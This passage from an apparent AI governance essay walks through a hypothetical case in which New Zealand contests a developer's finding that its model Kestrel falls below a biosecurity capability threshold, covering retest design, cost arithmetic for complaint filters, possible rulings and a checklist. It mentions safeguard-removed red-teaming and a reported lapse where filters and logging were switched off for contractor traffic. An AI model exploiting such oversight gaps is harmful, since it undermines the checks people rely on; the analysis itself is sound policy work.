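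The draft step borrows more than its one-week comment period from METR. In correspondence, METR learned that one of the 16 employees in Anthropic's staff survey had never directly answered the key question, although the company had reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the criticism from its updated review, but it also published the original review so readers could see what had changed. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

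### From the request to the retest

Larkfield answers New Zealand on March 15 with the experts' scoring sheets but no transcripts. New Zealand's scientists have no access to the unfiltered model, so they look for outside evidence. One source is the Bio Capabilities Index, in which the nonprofit SecureBio combines a model's results on several biosecurity tests into a single score. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* uses the index to track how useful models are becoming for work that could be misused. A high score would make New Zealand's doubts more plausible, but it could not show which step of Larkfield's reasoning was wrong.

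The complaint makes three objections:

- The crop exercise suggests that Kestrel can make up for missing expertise, which is close to the definition of the threshold.
- The RNA test gave Kestrel too small a budget to show what it can do.
- Larkfield ran most of the tests itself.

The panel admits the objections about the crop exercise and the budget. It rejects the objection about in-house testing because that objection, though accurate, does not identify a specific result that might be wrong. It also lets Pakistan take part, because Pakistani hospitals plan to use Kestrel and would suffer if a ruling cut off their access.

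Larkfield does not publish its weights, so the complaint does not automatically stop anything. The version of Kestrel with safety filters goes on sale on April 5 as planned. Laboratories that Larkfield had already approved keep access to the unfiltered version, but no others can get access until the ruling.

In the records, the reviewers find two problems with the crop exercise. All five teams used Kestrel, so the exercise compared specialists and generalists who both had its help. To find out whether Kestrel can replace a specialist, the testers should have compared generalists who had it with specialists who did not. Five teams were also too few to provide strong evidence for Larkfield, whatever the scores. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, luck alone would produce that result one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose the top two teams from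 five.

The reviewers therefore order a larger exercise, with eight teams of generalists using Kestrel and eight teams of specialists working without it. They keep the task of protecting a crop, so nobody has to plan a weapon. Each team has 15 working days. In a similar exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would have needed about that long to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Each team has one biologist, and each team using Kestrel also has an AI expert, for a total of 24 people. Paying each of them $1,500 a day costs $540,000.

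Checking whether the RNA test allowed enough tokens would be much cheaper. Eight attempts at each of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens would cost less than $36,000 at Anthropic's November prices. If the scores keep rising with the token budget, Larkfield's test did not show the limit of the model's ability.

The reviewers also need the right version of Kestrel. In the red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, participants generally used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, which still sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic thought the results were still relevant but said this modestly reduced its confidence. The reviewers ask Larkfield for both the version its experts used and the final version without filters.

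Before anyone starts work, the reviewers write down which result would support the finding. Current practice lacks this step. Even Mowshowitz, who agreed with the finding on Mythos 5.2, asked what kind of higher number would have triggered CB-2. For Kestrel, graders will score each plan out of 10 without knowing who wrote it. The finding stands if the specialists' average beats the generalists' by more than one point, at 95% confidence.

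The rule favors caution. If generalists using Kestrel clearly fall short of ordinary specialists, the model presumably cannot replace a world-leading one. But if they match ordinary specialists, it remains unclear whether the model could replace a world-leading one, who might still do much better.

### How strict the admission filter should be

Suppose developers make 20 below-threshold findings a year, two of them are wrong, and each of the 20 draws a complaint from some state. A loose filter admits complaints about 80% of the wrong findings and 20% of the sound ones, which leads to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.2 reviews a year. Only 1.6 of these, or 31%, concern a wrong finding, and the filter misses 0.4 wrong findings a year. A strict filter admits complaints about 50% of the wrong findings and 5% of the sound ones, which leads to 0.5 × 2 + 0.05 × 18 = 1.9 reviews a year. Of these, 53% concern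 a wrong finding, but the filter misses one wrong finding a year.

The error rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often such findings are wrong. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus even on how to model the underlying risks. The figure of 20 is probably low if it includes every new model. Anthropic alone published at least eight system cards from April 7, 2026 (Mythos Preview) to November 9 (Mythos 5.2). But some of those covered weaker models such as Sonnet 5, and a state would gain little by contesting a finding about a weaker model while a stronger one was on sale.

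The loose filter adds 3.3 reviews a year and catches 0.6 more wrong findings. Let *R* be the cost of a review and *M* the cost of missing a wrong finding. If every review reaches the right answer, the loose filter is better when

0.6 × *M* > 3.3 × *R*

or when *M* is more than 5.5 times *R*. If a review costs $3 million, counting the developer's time as well as the reviewers', a missed error has to cost more than $16.5 million. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong findings they examine, that figure doubles to $33 million.

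Which filter is better also depends a good deal on how many findings are wrong. If four of the 20 are wrong, the loose filter is better once a missed error costs three times as much as a review. If one finding is wrong every two years, the loose filter is better only once a missed error costs 20.5 times as much as a review.

If reviews don't delay the product, the loose filter looks better for a threat like an epidemic, where even 20.5 times $3 million is a small sum. But *R* includes the cost of any delay. If each review held up sales worth $40 million, *R* would be $43 million, and a missed error would have to cost about $237 million. A procedure that freezes releases therefore needs a stricter filter than one that lets them continue.

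Reviewers can get much of the benefit of the loose filter at a lower cost by admitting complaints freely but retesting a model only if the records leave doubt about the finding. Suppose reading the records costs $0.5 million and a retest costs $2.5 million, and that among admitted complaints, reviewers retest the model in 90% of cases where the finding is wrong and 25% of cases where it is sound.

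| | Strict filter, always retest | Loose filter, always retest | Loose filter, retest if in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints admitted each year | 1.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Retests | 1.9 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Cost | $5.7 million | $15.6 million | $8.5 million |
| Wrong findings missed | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

The version in the last column catches 0.44 more wrong findings a year than the strict filter, for about $2.8 million more. Retesting every admitted model would cost about another $7.2 million and catch only 0.16 more.

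A loose filter also needs more staff. At 74 days each, 5.2 reviews a year add up to 385 days of review, so the reviewers would usually have at least one case open and sometimes two or three. Releases also come in clusters. For example, Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 within five weeks.

### If the finding stands

In the first version of the ending, the specialists average 6.8 and the generalists with Kestrel average 4.1. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.7-point gap runs from 1.1 to 4.3. The whole interval is above one point, so the finding stands. The RNA scores improve a little at 10 million tokens and then level off.

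On June 2 the reviewers reject the complaint, and Larkfield can offer the unfiltered version to new laboratories. Because New Zealand complained in good faith, it pays its own expenses but not Larkfield's. The complaint has delayed wider access by 58 days, which harms Larkfield and any vaccine laboratory on the waiting list.

The ruling covers only the version of Kestrel that the reviewers tested, with the tools and budgets they used. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that the conclusions lapse once those assumptions no longer hold. If Larkfield later connects Kestrel to software that plans and checks laboratory work, it should not be able to cite the June ruling as proof that the combination is safe.

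### If the evidence is insufficient

Suppose instead that the specialists average 6.0 and the generalists 5.3. The gap is 0.7 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 2.3, and the RNA scores are still rising at 100 million tokens. The reviewers cannot say that Kestrel is above the threshold, but the evidence does not rule that out, so they reject the finding that it is below.

METR reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report, though about AI research rather than biology. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the company's evidence did not establish this. METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months on the market, that Opus 4.6 was automating research. Kestrel's reviewers have no comparable evidence. The public has had only the filtered version, for less than two months, and people working on a weapon would not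 announce it.

A ruling of "insufficient" could mean that a finding is badly argued but probably right, or that it may well be wrong. For each of Anthropic's main claims, METR separately rated the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with the claim. Kestrel's reviewers use the same headings. They fault the reasoning, call the information adequate after the retest, and mark their agreement as uncertain.

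Under the agreement, two restrictions take effect without a further vote. Larkfield cannot offer the unfiltered version to new laboratories, and public bodies in member states cannot sign new contracts for Kestrel until the company produces better evidence or adds the safeguards the threshold requires. Hospitals in Pakistan that signed before the ruling can keep using Kestrel.

To halve the width of the interval, Larkfield would need about four times as many teams, which would cost roughly $2.2 million. If the true gap is 0.7 points, even a perfect measurement would not support the finding. Larkfield chooses the safeguards on June 16.

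The ruling also affects Larkfield's other models. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 finding, Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2, partly because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. If Larkfield reasons the same way, a flaw in the Kestrel finding carries over to every model it compares with Kestrel. Larkfield circulated the draft finding for Kestrel's successor in mid-May, and New Zealand extends its complaint to that model instead of filing a new one.

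On September 1 the reviewers check that the new safeguards work on every route to the model, including those used by staff and contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters began when a setting switched off both blocking and logging for contractors' traffic, leaving no record that might have alerted anyone. Anthropic's staff later read the most worrying transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. For Kestrel, the reviewers send test requests through each route and ask to see them in the logs.

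### If the United States refuses access

In the last version, the US government cites export controls on April 7 and forbids Larkfield from showing foreign reviewers the transcripts or the unfiltered model. It used the same power to suspend Fable 5 in 2026. The reviewers do not treat the ban as an admission that Kestrel is dangerous.

On April 11 they offer two alternatives. American reviewers with security clearances could read the transcripts in Larkfield's offices, or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run the retest as the reviewers designed it and report only the scores. Under either option, nothing sensitive would leave the United States. The United States has until April 25 to accept and does not reply.

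On April 28, 39 days after the filing, the reviewers declare the finding "unverified," much as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea's nuclear material. They list what they asked for, what they received and what they offered. They disregard the red-teaming because they could not read the transcripts, and they decide the five-team crop exercise is too small to support the finding on its own.

When a government refuses access, the consequences have to be the same as for insufficient evidence. If they were milder, a developer with a doubtful finding would benefit from a refusal and might quietly ask its government for one. Larkfield therefore loses contracts over a decision it did not make, which gives it a reason to press Washington to accept one of the alternatives.

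New Zealand could also ask for help from within Larkfield. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, though according to The Next Web it had not done so by August 2026. If Larkfield had a similar body, that body could hire American auditors, whom the export rules would not exclude, but New Zealand would learn only their conclusion.

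Otherwise, Kestrel stays on sale in the United States and in every country outside the agreement, with whatever safeguards Larkfield chooses. New Zealand has a public record of the refusal and some commercial pressure on Larkfield, but it is no better protected against a pathogen made abroad than it was in March.

### A checklist for proposed procedures

These questions apply to any proposal for contesting a below-threshold finding. If the host state can stop a review on its own, or if reviewers can never use the unfiltered model, good answers to the other questions will not make up for either problem.

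- How many days before release can other states read the draft finding?
- Can a single state file with a specific, plausible doubt, without first proving that the finding is wrong?
- Who can stop a review, and does the host state have a vote?
- Can reviewers question the finding itself, or only whether the developer followed its own rules?
- Can they test the version that the developer tested, with its safeguards off?
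- Do they write down in advance which results would support the finding?
- Who loses if the evidence settles nothing?
- Does each step have a deadline, including payments and court challenges, and does the case move on if someone misses it?
- Does a refusal of access cost the developer at least as much as an unfavorable ruling?
- What happens after an unfavorable ruling without anyone's further consent?
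- Does the ruling apply to the next model if the developer relies on the same evidence?
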